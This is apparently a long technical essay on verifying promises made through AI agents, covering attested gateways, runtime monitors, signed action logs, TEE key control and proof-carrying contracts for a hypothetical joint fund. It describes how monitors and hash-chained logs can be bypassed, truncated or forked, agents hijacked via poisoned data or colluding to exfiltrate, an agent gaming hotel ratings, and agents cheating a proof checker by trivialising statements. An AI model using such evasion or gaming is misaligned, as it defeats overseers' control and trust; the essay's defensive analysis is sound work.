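|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions for sandboxed agents | 18 | 15 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
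| MCP tools | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| System calls (requests that ordinary programs make to the kernel) | 21 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 59 | 43 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

Son thinks ten of the 16 unmediated paths need no check because they only look up information about the system or don't touch anything the gateway protects. The other six reach protected resources, and Son plans to bring them under the gateway in a later release.

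The gateway mediates 73 percent of all the paths, or 88 percent if we leave out the ten harmless ones. Neither percentage helps a relying party much, since one suitable path is enough to break a promise. B would need to know whether any of the six remaining unmediated paths can produce the effect that the commitment covers. Which paths count as harmless also depends on the promise. A read-only path is harmless when the promise concerns payments, but a promise to keep something secret might require a check on reading as well.

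The count should be treated with some caution, because Son made it on Son's own system during a single run of the machine and lists a trial by outside attackers as future work. It covers calls that the agent makes directly and waits on. Son says it does not rule out flaws in the kernel, errors in the compiler that keeps the sandbox separate, or tampering with the hardware. The kernel has about 194,000 lines of code, and a flaw anywhere in it could compromise the gateway, so it is hard to see how anyone could meet Anderson's third demand here. Even so, Son's revised claim is more useful than the original because it identifies what remains unchecked, which a relying party who had accepted "100 percent mediated" would have had no reason to ask about.

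A mediated call may still be harmful. In Son's test of 101 tool calls, the gateway stopped 30 of the 37 dangerous calls and also 9 of the 64 harmless ones. Without the language model, it stopped only 10 of the dangerous calls. B is better off here because P compares the payee with a fixed list instead of classifying calls as dangerous or harmless.

Son's system, unlike Jin and colleagues', offers no attestation. It also loads its language model without checking a signature, so a remote party cannot confirm which gateway or model is running. B needs both the list of routes and the attestation report.

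### What a formal proof covers

*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) proves that a monitor can hold an agent to a written contract whatever the agent tries to do. The agents in the paper look for security weaknesses in clients' websites. An action the client has paid for on one site may be a crime on another. A contract states which targets are in scope, which kinds of effect it allows and forbids, how much of each resource the agent may use, and where it may send its findings.

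The joint fund's contract would be short. After payments *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, the monitor may admit a further payment *x* only if

payee(*x*) is on *L*, and amount(*x*₁) + … + amount(*x*ₙ) + amount(*x*) ≤ 10,000.

The theorem is that for every finite sequence of proposed actions, the actions the monitor admits satisfy the contract. In the proof, the history of admitted actions starts empty, so it breaks no rule. A refused action leaves the history unchanged, and an admitted action is added only after it passes the monitor's test. The proof doesn't depend on what the agent wants, so it also holds for an agent that an attacker has hijacked. David and colleagues checked the core proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments.

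This is a large gain for B, who no longer has to predict what a language model will do. B has to trust the monitor, the points where it intercepts actions, and the text of the contract. But the theorem only covers the monitor's history. To apply it to the bank's history, which B cares about, David and colleagues assume that the monitor receives a correct event for every real effect of the kinds they model, before the effect happens. They call this the Effect Observability Assumption. Lean does not check it, and they leave it to whoever deploys the system to make it true.

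The finance director's payment breaks the assumption because it appears in the bank's history but not in the monitor's. David and colleagues likewise say that when tools bypass the monitor, the premise is false and the theorem doesn't apply. A gateway could sign its history and send it to B, but the signed history would still omit any payments that didn't go through the gateway.

The monitor can also record an effect without the part that matters. In the web-testing example, it records each request's destination and type but not its contents, so two requests can look identical in its records when only one carries a secret. The fund would have a similar problem if P compared suppliers' names while the bank paid by account number. To avoid this, P would have to compare account numbers.

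A monitor's location partly determines what it can detect. David and colleagues note that a monitor in the operating system can detect which server an agent contacts, but encryption hides the type of web request, so a rule about request types needs a monitor that acts before encryption. Likewise, a network filter on A's server might detect a connection to the bank but not whom the agent is paying. B should mark a route as checked only if the check covers the payee.

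### Promises that a monitor cannot enforce

If A closes every open route and P can observe everything it needs, P can enforce the promise to pay only listed suppliers, but it still could not enforce some other promises. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) studied monitors that watch a single run of a system and stop it when it is about to break a rule. It showed that these monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that something bad must never happen.

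A monitor can judge a run only by what has happened so far, so it can reject the run only after a breach that nothing later could repair. A payment to an unlisted account is such a breach. But a monitor could never reject a run for breaking the promise "The fund will eventually pay its suppliers", because however many days pass without a payment, one tomorrow would still keep the promise.

Promises of secrecy are hard to monitor for a different reason. B might want A's agent not to reveal B's prices. Whether a message reveals them can depend on what the agent would have written if the prices had been different, but a monitor can observe only what the agent did write. Schneider notes that monitors deal with such cases by enforcing a stricter rule, such as one that forbids a program to send any message after it has read a file. That rule would protect the prices but also block every harmless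 message the agent had to send afterward.

Adding a deadline to a commitment to do something eventually is not enough to let a monitor enforce it, even though Schneider counts a maximum waiting time as a safety property. Basin, Jugé and colleagues showed this in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), which separates the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the passing of time. A monitor can enforce a rule against logging in for three minutes after a failure, because it can refuse the login. But it cannot enforce a rule that a delivery must follow within three minutes of a request, because stopping the system when the time runs out will not produce the delivery.

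Suppose A had promised to put its own 5,000 into the fund by day 3. P could notice on day 4 that the money was missing, but by then A would have broken the promise. The firms would do better to agree that nothing leaves the fund until A's 5,000 has arrived. P can enforce that, because it only has to refuse payments.

The promise to return unspent money to B on day 30 is harder to recast as a prohibition. David and colleagues mention that monitors that can edit a system's actions can enforce some rules beyond safety properties, and P could be written to send the refund itself. But A can stop P at any time. If P is the only route out of the fund, stopping it does not break the promise about suppliers, because no payment can leave. The refund cannot leave either, so B's 5,000 stays in the fund until A starts P again.

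## Checking whether signed action records leave anything out

Listing every route out of the fund is slow, and B may never be certain that the list is complete. Some developers now offer relying parties a different kind of evidence, a signed record of each action an agent takes. If A gave B such a record for all 30 days, B would only have to compare the payees with the supplier list. *RATS and Behavioral Evidence* (2026) explains that attestation alone cannot replace this record, because a successful check gives the relying party no verifiable record of what the machine did afterwards. The paper is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, so it is still work in progress and lapses after six months unless its author renews it.

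Every line of a record can be genuine while the one payment that matters is missing.

### One payment through an attested gateway

*Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026) describes Confidential MCP, in which a gateway inside a TEE checks an agent's tool calls against a written policy and signs a record of them. An open-source version is available. Suppose P is such a gateway, its policy contains the supplier list, and on day 3 the agent is about to pay 1,200 to a paper merchant on the list.

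1. Before it accepts any calls, the gateway hashes its own code, policy and settings, and the TEE includes the result in the attestation report. B can compare the policy's hash with that of the policy the two firms agreed.
2. The agent sends the payment call to the gateway instead of to the tool server, the program that turns such calls into instructions to the bank.
3. The gateway applies the policy. It can allow a call, refuse it or remove part of its contents. Here it allows the call.
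4. The gateway adds the call and its decision to a log and forwards the call to the tool server.
5. At the end of the session, the gateway signs a record with a key that never leaves the TEE. The record contains the policy's hash, the tools the agent called, the decision on each call, and the length of the log. A can also set the gateway to sign a record for every call.

B can check the record without relying on A's word, which is an improvement on an ordinary log. The project's June 2026 package page, *cMCP*, points out that anyone who holds an ordinary log's signing key can rebuild a valid-looking log afterwards.

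B should check the gateway's settings as well as its policy. In "enforcing" mode, which is the default, the gateway blocks calls that the policy forbids. In "advisory" mode it logs the refusal and lets the call proceed, and in "silent" mode it neither logs nor blocks anything. The quick-start instructions use advisory mode. If A left it on, a payment to A's own account would go through, and B would later receive a properly signed record that the policy had refused the payment. The gateway also runs on machines without a TEE. Its records then carry a signature but no hardware proof, according to the newer documentation, *cMCP (Confidential MCP)*.

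Siddique says the record currently covers only what happens at the gateway. The tool server is outside the TEE, and attesting it is left for a later phase. So B learns that the gateway allowed a payment of 1,200 to the merchant, but not whether the tool server forwarded that instruction, changed the account number or sent it twice.

The finance director's payment on day 12 is a bigger problem, because it never reaches the gateway. The gateway receives the same calls, and so signs the same record, whether or not the director takes the money. The project is developing an experimental sandbox to stop the agent from bypassing the gateway, but the sandbox would not apply to the director.

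### What a TRACE record contains

The gateway writes its records in a format called TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence). On 25 August 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, announced that it was taking over the format from OPAQUE, the confidential computing company where Siddique works. AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi helped to develop it. The package page *TRACE* gives an example record for a payment agent, with these main fields:

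| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Subject | An identifier for the agent |
| Model | The model's provider, name, version and a hash of its weights |
| Runtime | The type of TEE and its measurement |
| Policy | The policy's hash and version, and whether the gateway enforces it |
| Data class | How sensitive the data is, such as "confidential" |
| Tool transcript | A hash of the log of tool calls, and the number of calls |
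| Build provenance | Which build service produced the software |
| Appraisal | A verifier's verdict on the attestation evidence |
| Transparency | A link to an entry in a public registry |
| Key | The public key for checking the signature |

The tool transcript is the field most relevant to B's question. In the example, the call count is three, which includes only the calls that the gateway logged.

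TRACE is still a preview. The June version was a 0.1 draft, and its developers warned of incompatible changes before version 1.0. The Linux Foundation reports nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, though downloads don't measure how many firms rely on the records. Siddique says the checking software has verified genuine AMD and Intel reports from two commercial clouds.

### Why a hash chain can look whole when it isn't

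A record has integrity if nobody has changed it since the program signed it. A set of records is complete if it includes every covered action. Let *R* be the set of payments in the records and *X*, as before, the set of all covered payments. B can check that every payment in *R* went to a payee on the supplier list. This check is enough to show that A kept its promise only if *X* ⊆ *R*, meaning that no covered payment is missing from the records.

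Most of these designs protect their logs with a hash chain. Suppose A's agent has made five payments, and the fourth broke the promise.

| Record | Day | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1,200 to the paper merchant |
| 2 | 5 | 800 to the printer |
| 3 | 8 | 2,000 to the furniture maker |
| 4 | 12 | 4,000 to an account not on the list |
| 5 | 15 | 500 to the printer |

Each record carries a hash computed from its own contents and the hash before it:

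*h*ₙ = H(record *n*, *h*ₙ₋₁), where *h*₀ is a string of zeros.

*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), an IETF draft, builds its chain in almost this way, but also includes the time and the agent's identity in each hash.

If A changes the payee in record 4 to the furniture maker, *h*₄ changes, and *h*₅ no longer matches. B notices when it recomputes the hashes. But if A holds the signing key, it can recompute both hashes and sign the records again. B will then notice only if it already has a copy of the old *h*₅. Keeping the key inside a TEE prevents this, provided the program there does not sign altered records.

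A could instead give B only records 1 to 3. All the hashes would match and all the signatures would be valid, because A's agent would have produced the same chain if it had stopped after three payments.

Or A could write a new record 4, showing 4,000 to the furniture maker, attach it to *h*₃, and add a new record 5. A could then show this chain to B and the original to its own auditor. Both chains pass every check, so B and the auditor can discover the conflict only by comparing what they received. In another IETF draft, *Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures*, Sokolov (2026) notes that a hash chain alone prevents neither of these tricks, which engineers call truncation and equivocation.

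Confidential MCP makes both harder. The signed record contains the log's length, so B would notice if A shortened a session's log. But A could withhold the record of a whole session, or run several gateways, each with its own log. Since July 2026, MCP has let any request go to any copy of a server, and Siddique concludes that no single component now sees a whole interaction. If A runs three gateways, B needs all three sets of records and has to know that there are three gateways.

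### Counters, witnesses and bank statements

Numbering the records helps detect some omissions. Under Emirdag's rules, verification fails unless each number is one higher than the last, so A cannot drop record 4 and keep record 5 without failing verification. B cannot detect records missing from the end without knowing what the last number should be. To find out, B could send the gateway a nonce and ask for a signed statement of its latest number. If that number is five and A has handed over three records, two are missing.

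The nonce is useful only if B's software checks it. Sokolov sent test reports from an emulated security chip to Project Veraison, an open-source verifier. Veraison rejected a report with an altered byte and one with a different recorded outcome. But the part of Veraison that handled these reports did not compare nonces, so it could have accepted an old report as current.

Emirdag suggests that a gap in the numbers would reveal a suppressed action even if an attacker controlled the software that captures the agent's actions. This is true only if the action had already received a number, because an action that the software never captures gets no number and leaves no gap.

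An outside witness can prevent A from showing different chains to different people. In Emirdag's draft, the agent's operator submits each record to an independent custodian within 300 seconds of capturing it. The custodian checks that the record follows the previous one, stores it permanently and returns a signed receipt. Once the custodian has the true record 4, it will refuse the false one, and B can ask the custodian for the records instead of A. Emirdag acknowledges that an operator and a custodian who work together could fabricate or suppress records undetected. Even an honest custodian has only the records A submits. The draft requires a record of every payment, but A's software captures the records and could leave one out.

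Stronger proof of each entry does not solve the problem either. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the operator of the agent's machine may be dishonest. Its system, VET, starts with a document listing the agent's components and the kind of proof each one requires. For calls to outside services that need a password or secret key, the paper recommends Web Proofs, in which a third party vouches for the transcript of an encrypted connection, so the operator cannot invent a reply from the service. Calls with these proofs typically take less than three times as long as calls without them.

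VET would stop A from passing off its own decision as the agent's, which Grigor and colleagues say developers of other agents have done for money. But they acknowledge that an operator can suppress outputs or show only a selection. For example, A could run a trading agent ten times and publish only the proof of its best decision. They use "completeness" in the sense used for proof systems, which means that the verifier accepts every honest proof, not that it receives every output.

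The bank's records come much closer to what B needs, because the bank knows about every payment it carried out. If the bank statement for day 15 lists six payments and the gateway's records contain five, one payment bypassed the gateway. B can tell this without knowing which login or browser A used. Sokolov likewise has an auditor compare an agent's signed records with those of the service that received the instruction, since even signed records are still the agent's own report of what it did.

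If the bank refuses to deal with B, A could in principle use a Web Proof to show that a statement came from the bank's website. The bank wouldn't have to change its systems.

A statement still arrives after the money has gone. This delay may be acceptable if A can break its promise only gradually. If the bank limits withdrawals to 500 a day and B compares the records every evening, B can raise the alarm when only a small part of the fund has been lost.

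### Watching behaviour instead of waiting for calls

A gateway records only what an agent sends to it, whereas AEGIS, the monitor for agents on shared supercomputers, records what an agent does whether or not it cooperates. *Attestation is All You Need* makes a good case for this approach. An agent hijacked through a poisoned file still has its owner's valid login and permissions, so it passes identity and access checks, and the hijacking has to be detected from its behaviour.

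AEGIS begins with a profile of what the agent's job requires: which files it may read, which servers it may contact, which tools it may run and how much data it may send. A probe in each computer's operating system records when the agent opens files, makes network connections or starts programs. Every second, AEGIS signs a bundle of this evidence and sends it to a central verifier, which compares it with the profile and checks whether agents are passing data to one another. AEGIS can slow the agent, cut off its access to files or stop it, depending on how serious a violation is. An agent that skipped a gateway would still have to open a network connection, and the probe would record it.

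The researchers tested four attacks: instructions hidden in shared data, instructions left in a temporary folder by another user's job, a compromised tool, and two agents working together to smuggle data out. AEGIS detected each attack in all three trials, after a median of about half a second. Verification used less than 0.055 percent of the processor's time. On recordings of the same attacks, none of the four alternative defences detected more than two attacks. AEGIS raised no false alarms in 42 harmless actions across six workflows.

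These results are good, but the test was small. Even if the harmless actions were a random sample, zero alarms in 42 would be consistent with a false alarm rate of up to about 7 percent. When the researchers switched off any one of four specialised checks, AEGIS missed the attack corresponding to that check and no others. An unanticipated attack might therefore get through, and the researchers acknowledge that AEGIS does not treat an action as a violation unless the profile restricts it.

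Half a second is fast enough to protect a large dataset, because the agents in the tests had typically sent only 50 to 519 bytes when AEGIS detected them. But a payment instruction can fit in 519 bytes. Shortening the reporting interval to a tenth of a second cut the delay to 50 milliseconds, which still might be too slow to stop a payment. The researchers acknowledge that AEGIS detects the first violation but does not prevent it.

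AEGIS also assumes that the operating system and the cluster's operators are trustworthy. That makes sense for a research centre protecting itself from hijacked agents. But in the joint fund, A runs the machine, so B would rely on A's operating system for evidence against A.

### Checking at the point of effect

B would do better if something checked each payment where it takes effect, before the money moves. Das (2026) proposes this in an IETF draft, *Attestation-Bound Execution Finality for AI Accelerators and Confidential Workloads*. An agent's request has no effect at first. A validator considers the request, the attestation result and the policy, and if it approves, it issues a short-lived authorisation containing a hash of the exact request. The system that can produce the effect, which Das calls the finality sink, recomputes the hash from the request it has received. It acts only if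 the two hashes match and the authorisation is still valid and unused.

Das sets out ten test cases for a payment of 100 dollars. The system must accept the original request once and reject a request that raises the amount to 100,000, one that changes the destination, and a second use of the same authorisation. These cases are only a specification so far, and the draft contains no working implementation or test results. Das also acknowledges that the protection fails if an attacker can produce the same effect by another path. In the planned test, the payment service can be reached only through the gateway that performs the check.

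For the joint fund, the bank is the natural place for the check. If the bank refuses any payment that lacks a valid authorisation from P, B no longer has to find every browser and password at A. The records also become complete, because every payment that takes effect has an authorisation and the bank's list of used authorisations therefore includes every member of *X*.

This works only if the bank applies the rule to every channel, including its branches and payments already scheduled, and if A cannot switch the rule off alone. B also has to trust the bank to follow the rule, but B already trusts the bank to hold the money.

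Many promises have no receiver who can do this.

| Promise | Who could refuse | Would refusal be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| The fund pays only listed suppliers | The bank | Yes, if it refuses through every channel |
| A's agent deletes nothing from a shared database | The company that runs the database | Yes, if that company is independent of A |
| A buys nothing from B's rival | The rival | No, because the rival wants the sale |
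| A does not reveal B's prices | Anybody who might hear them | No, because one willing listener is enough |
| A does not train a model on B's data | Nobody outside A | No, because A can do it on its own machines |
| A returns unspent money on day 30 | B | No, because refusing a payment cannot produce one |

The firms can sometimes reword a promise so that a suitable receiver exists. Checking "A will spend no more than 10,000 on supplies" would require every bank and seller A might use to cooperate, but checking "No more than 10,000 will leave this account" requires only one bank to do so. The second promise is weaker, though, because A could still buy supplies with other money.

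Even a willing bank may not be able to read attestation reports. Banks usually check a password or a cryptographic key, and either would work for the finance director as well as for P. The bank could still refuse everything P has not authorised if it accepted only one key and only P held it.

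## Giving the attested program sole control of accounts and keys

P has sole control of an account if the bank accepts payment instructions only when a certain key has signed them, and only P can sign with that key. Every payment the bank carries out from the account has then passed P's check. An attestation report is good evidence that only P can sign with the key, but almost no evidence that the bank requires the key's signature for every payment.

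### A key that P makes for itself

P can make its payment key the same way as the key for its connection with B, keeping the private key inside the TEE and putting a hash of the public key in its report. B again reads the source to confirm that P never exports the private key, and also that P never signs a payment without checking the payee against the supplier list. If the source passes and the chip is sound, only P can have produced a valid signature.

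Nous Research, an AI developer, used this method for an agent's wallet on Ethereum, a public blockchain. It calls this the simple case because whoever has the private key controls the money, and there is no password reset or help desk that could give someone else access.

B's evidence has to start when the key is created, because if A made the key on a laptop and loaded it into P afterwards, A could still have a copy, however good P's code is. A could offer to delete the copy, but B has no way to check that A has deleted every one. Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2024) point out in *Liquefaction* that once somebody has disclosed a key, nobody can ever prove exclusive possession of it again.

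Old signatures can also move funds, as Austgen and colleagues note. Suppose P signs anything it receives during a test phase and starts checking payees only on day 0. A could collect a signed payment to its own account during the test and hand it to the bank on day 12, without using P again. B should want a key that has signed only under the final rules.

### Taking over an account that has a password

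Most accounts have a password and a company that helps customers who lose it. In October 2024, people from Nous Research and Flashbots, a blockchain research group, tried to give a program sole control of such an account. Their agent, TEE_HEE, which posted on X, went live on 29 October, according to Phala's *truth of AI Agent*. Phala supplied the software that ran the agent inside an Intel TEE.

The developers wanted to prove that no human was writing the posts. Outsiders find this hard to judge. Nous Research says that Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a large following, needed people to post its replies or manage its login, but *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) describes it as managing its account independently. Nobody could have told which was true by reading the posts, and a developer who promised to forget the password couldn't have proved that they had.

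TEE_HEE's program took over the account in five steps.

1. The developers gave it the address and password of an email account at Cock.li, a provider that lets users have no recovery option. The program checked that the account had none, then generated a new password inside the TEE and replaced the old one.
2. It opened a web browser inside the TEE, logged in to X and replaced that password in the same way.
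3. It changed the X account's contact address to the email account from step 1.
4. It deleted any phone number, disconnected every app that had permission to use the account, and logged out every existing session.
5. It obtained an access token, a credential that lets software post without using the password, and began posting every 30 minutes.

Each change removed a route by which the developers could have posted.

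| Route to the X account | What closed it |
|---|---|
| The old X password | A new password, made inside the TEE |
| A password reset by email | A contact address that only the program can open |
| Recovery of the email account itself | A new email password and no recovery options |
| A password reset by phone | Deleting the phone number |
| An app with earlier permission to post | Disconnecting all apps |
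| A browser that was already logged in | Ending all sessions |

The developers could have reset the new X password by email until the program also changed the account's contact address. The order of the steps can matter too, because the developers could have logged in again with the old password if the program had ended the sessions before changing it.

The timing of the attestation report also mattered. Nous Research says the program produced the report, which named the account, immediately after resetting the account's password. If so, a report naming the account could exist only once the program had taken exclusive control. Someone checking this claim would need to confirm in the source code that the program also completes the deletions in step 4 before producing the report. Otherwise, the developers could have had a valid report while they still had a working session.

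All this establishes sole control only if the table is complete, meaning that there were no ways to post from the account besides the six the program closed and the program's own access. But X's software determines which ways exist, and it runs on X's servers, where no report covers it. Suppose X let users authorize a colleague's account to post for them. The program would have left that permission in place, because it wasn't written to check for it, and the report would have been identical.

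### What other people could still do to TEE_HEE

X can suspend an account or give someone access to it. To X, TEE_HEE's takeover would have looked much like a theft, because the password and contact address changed and every existing user was logged out. Companies try to reverse thefts. A post on a blockchain project's forum, *Onyx Protocol Twitter/X Incident (And possibility to recover stolen funds)*, describes an intruder who changed the password and second login factor of the project's X account on 1 July. The project's community opened several support tickets and had the account back on 9 July. A developer who pretended to be the victim of a theft could regain an account in the same way.

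The text of TEE_HEE's posts also came from outside the attested program, from language models it queried through a service called OpenRouter. Nous Research acknowledges that it trusted OpenRouter to run the models faithfully. Anyone able to alter the replies could have changed what the account posted without learning its password.

Some of the setup was also hard to check. Phala explains that the settings file used to start the program contained secret keys, so the developers couldn't publish it. They published a cryptographic proof that the file named the right program, without revealing the rest. The proof covers only the line with the program's name, so a checker still couldn't tell whether another setting changed how the program behaved.

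The developers could switch TEE_HEE off by unplugging the one machine it ran on. They had also arranged to get the account back by having the program print the passwords, seven days after launch, to a log they could read. The project's own description, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* (2024), lists "irrevocable delegation" among its core requirements and the seven-day recovery period among its security features, although the recovery period means the delegation can be irrevocable for at most a week.

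A timed release is a sensible precaution for an experiment, but it means the program has sole control only until the release. If P had the same feature, A would have the fund's credentials from day 7. When the money left on day 12, B would still have a report that passed every check, and only someone who had read the source code would know that P's sole control had ended on day 7.

### Lending out a single post

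Earlier that month, Flashbots had helped with a more modest stunt that let one community member post from the X account of Bobu, a cartoon character whose owners decide together how to use him. A second show asked audience volunteers to lend their own accounts for one post each. Sun, MacArthur and colleagues explain in *TEE-enabled Social Games* that X's permission screen offered apps broad access to read, post and follow, although the show needed only one post from each account. An ordinary app could have kept the access token and used it again.

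The show's software, Teleport, therefore kept each token inside a TEE and used it once. A program on a public blockchain recorded which tokens had already been used to post. Such a record has to be outside the TEE, because a TEE program that restarts from an old saved file may have lost track of what it has already done. Teleport's developers also offered single-post links with conditions enforced by a language model, such as a rule that the post must be about cute cats. They presented Teleport as a small experiment in credible commitments and warned that nobody had audited it.

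Teleport controlled the token, but the volunteers kept their accounts. They could post whatever they liked, delete the show's post afterwards or withdraw permission. Sun and colleagues call this arrangement partial encumbrance, and say that it was enough for a magic show but that high-stakes uses may need control of the whole account. I think the choice depends more on who needs protection from whom than on the size of the stakes.

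Control of the token was enough to protect the volunteers from the show. But B needs protection from A, who owns the account, so P would have to control the whole account.

One part of Teleport's design handles completeness well. Users had to be sure that the website asking for permission led to the TEE. Public logs record the security certificates that authorities issue for web addresses, so an auditor could list every certificate for the show's address and match each one with an attestation report. The developers did not control that list. TEE_HEE had no comparable public list of ways into an X account.

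### Keys under hidden conditions

Sometimes a relying party needs the opposite assurance, that a key's holder is free to use it. Suppose A promises to compensate B from a cryptocurrency wallet holding 5,000 if the fund pays the wrong account. A signs a message with the wallet's key to show that the wallet belongs to A. But under a deal with a lender, C, A may already have put that key into a TEE that lets A sign messages but not payments. The signature would still be valid, but A could not use the wallet to compensate B.

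Austgen and colleagues built a wallet platform, Liquefaction, to show that such deals are practical. It keeps a private key in a TEE and sets conditions on the key's use, so that several people can rent or share what looks like one person's wallet. The arrangement leaves no direct trace on the blockchain, so B would learn nothing from the wallet's history. The blockchain company Oasis says in *Privana* that it has turned the idea into a working service.

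One defence against this is a proof of complete knowledge, which Kelkar and colleagues introduced. *DAO Decentralization* (2023), which studies bribery in online organisations whose members vote with digital tokens, explains that the proof establishes that somebody has shown, or could have shown, the whole private key to an eavesdropper. A wallet that holds its key under conditions can't safely produce this proof, because anyone who sees the whole key can ignore the conditions.

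*SPoCK* (D'Antona, Hoffmann and Pietrzak, 2026) explains that in earlier designs of the proof, the key's holder must compute a hash function on a huge number of inputs. The method assumes that a TEE, or a group of people who each hold part of the key, could handle only a fraction of them. The holder must therefore know the remaining inputs in the clear, and those are enough to reconstruct the key. Even an honest holder struggles with so much computation, so the suggestion was to use old Bitcoin-mining machines. *SPoCK* makes the holder compute the hashes one after another, which gives useful security with far fewer hashes and could let honest users run the proof on standard hardware. It also proposes a version that needs a lot of memory, for better protection against TEEs. All these designs assume limits on what protected hardware can do, so faster TEEs would weaken them.

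Liquefaction proves that hidden conditions are possible, whereas a proof of complete knowledge concerns one particular key. Such a proof would help B with the wallet, but it would not help B establish that P has sole control of the fund's key, because there B wants the key to be unreadable outside P. If somebody produced the proof for P's key, B should keep its money, but B learns nothing if nobody does, since a person with a stolen copy can stay quiet.

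### An agent that nobody can correct

Sole control takes power away from A's staff, including the power to fix problems. Hu and colleagues studied this problem by interviewing thirteen people who had experience with agents that hold their own keys, and by analysing ten public recordings. Many of their interviewees liked these agents because no human could steal the money. One said that people who deposit money with an agent need proof that nobody will hijack it, and that a TEE is the only solution.

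However, a TEE does not make the language model inside it reliable. Another experiment, SPORE.FUN, let agents issue digital tokens and produce new agents. One interviewee described how attackers filled an agent's X feed with messages about somebody else's token until the agent believed it owned the token. An ordinary agent's operator could step in at that point, but Hu and colleagues say that agents of this kind have no kill switch by default, and that adding one defeats the purpose because it returns control to a human.

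The study reports what builders of these systems think and doesn't measure how often the agents fail. Its dilemma is real for an agent that must be free of all human influence, as TEE_HEE was meant to be, but keeping a commitment usually doesn't require that much independence. The fund promises that no money will go to an unlisted account, and a person who can stop payments can't break that promise unless they can also make payments or replace P.

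Some of the remedies in the study only prevent actions. SPORE.FUN's developers added a switch that stops an agent if its market value falls for two weeks. Other interviewees suggested human counsellors who could veto risky actions, or cutting off the data and services that an agent depends on. A could have all of these without endangering the promise to pay only listed suppliers. One interviewee's company lets a single key, a group of keys or a vote decide who may update an agent. An update can add actions as well as remove them, so B would need a say in every update.

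Stopping an agent still has drawbacks. One interviewee said it is technically very hard to prove that an agent has shut down for good. If A can stop the agent, A can also freeze B's money and bargain over its release, so the firms need a way to get the money out without P.

### What the joint fund would need

The bank would have to do most of the work.

1. A opens a new account for the fund, and the bank confirms to B directly that it has no cards, other users or scheduled payments.
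2. P makes its signing key inside the TEE. B checks the report and reads the source, looking for any instruction that would export the key, release it before day 30 or sign a payment without checking the payee.
3. The bank registers P's public key as the only means of ordering a payment, and refuses instructions by password, by telephone or in a branch.
4. The bank agrees to replace the key or change these rules only if A and B both ask.
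5. The bank agrees that after day 30 it will return half of whatever is left to each firm, without waiting for P.
6. B pays in.

B should pay last, after the bank has closed the other routes, because A can use them until then. TEE_HEE's report had to come last for the same reason.

A copy of the agent on another server could not pay anyone under these rules, because it would lack the key. If P's machine broke down on day 12, the two firms could register a new key together. If A stopped P on day 1 out of spite, B would get its 5,000 back but not the 1,000 it hoped to gain.

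Without the bank's help, A could try TEE_HEE's method and let P take over an ordinary online banking login. This would work badly, because a careful bank would rightly restore A's access if A's finance director showed identification and said that a program had changed the password. TEE_HEE's developers chose an email provider that would not do this. The firms could also keep the fund in cryptocurrency, where nobody can restore a login, but then their suppliers would have to accept it, and the money would be lost if P's machine failed and the only key was on it.

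This arrangement is less convenient for A. If a listed supplier changes its bank account on day 12, A cannot correct the list until B agrees, so the supplier has to wait.

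## Confining the agent and requiring a proof before each action

The arrangement with the bank works for the joint fund because the promise is simple, and P only has to compare each payee with a list. An agent that arranges a holiday has to spend money, judge hotels and send personal documents, and it may have to change its plans after every reply. A list can't cover all of that. Ciliberto and colleagues designed Proof-Carrying Contracts for such jobs. They confine the agent to a sandbox and require it to attach a mathematical proof to every action it takes outside the sandbox.

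### The Airlock

The two parties write their agreement in a formal language. Before signing it, they use attestation to confirm which build of the Airlock, a sandbox with published source code, is running. After they sign, the agent runs inside the Airlock. The Airlock holds whatever the contract entrusts to it, such as money or a passport, and the agent can affect the outside world only by calling the tools that the contract lists.

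Each call goes through four steps.

1. The Airlock reads the current state of affairs (bookings, spending, messages) and shows the agent the part that the contract lets it see.
2. The agent chooses a call and writes a proof that the contract's clauses will hold throughout the call, whatever the outside services reply.
3. The Airlock works out for itself which statement the proof has to establish, and a small program checks the proof against that statement.
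4. If the proof is correct, the Airlock runs the call once and records it in a log that both parties can read. If not, nothing runs, and the agent gets an error message and can try again.

The Airlock must form the statement to be proved, because an agent that supplied its own could pick a trivial one. Ciliberto and colleagues mention agents that cheated a proof-submission system by changing the notation so that a hard statement became trivial to prove.

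The scheme relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. The implementation uses the proof checker Lean, as David and colleagues did for their monitor. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes a proof of roughly 17 million lines, far too long for a person to read, that Lean's developers ran through the checker within a day of its announcement. The agent has to find the proof, either by itself or with help from any other program. Nobody has to trust the agent, because the checker rejects wrong proofs.

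### A family hires a travel agency

The paper's main example is a contract between a family and a travel agency. The agency's agent must arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa, and the family cannot inspect the agent.

| Term | What the parties agree |
|---|---|
| Budget | Commitments never exceed 2,000 EUR, including fees |
| Hotels | Every hotel booked has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10 |
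| Ratings | A language model with a fixed prompt rates hotels from photos and reviews |
| Passport | The Airlock holds it and may send it only to the consulate |
| Goal | Confirmed bookings for all three nights, and a visa |
| Fee | The Airlock holds 300 EUR in escrow, separate from the budget, and pays the agency on proof of the goal |
| Expiry | If the consulate refuses the visa, or 30 days pass, the Airlock refunds the 300 EUR |

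If *x* stands for the Airlock's records of the task, the clauses that must hold at every moment are:

*x*.spent ≤ 2000, *x*.discl ⊆ {consulate}, and *x*.rating(*h*) ≥ 7 for every booked hotel *h*,

where *x*.discl is the set of recipients to whom the Airlock has disclosed the passport.

The paper describes a session with a dishonest agent. Hotel Belvedere pays the agency a commission, so the agent tries to book it for 260 EUR. The booking would make the third clause false because the Airlock has no rating for Belvedere. A false statement has no proof, so the Airlock rejects the call. The agent then requests a rating and gets a 5. It requests the rating again to try to get a higher one, but the Airlock returns the same 5 because it keeps the first answer on record.

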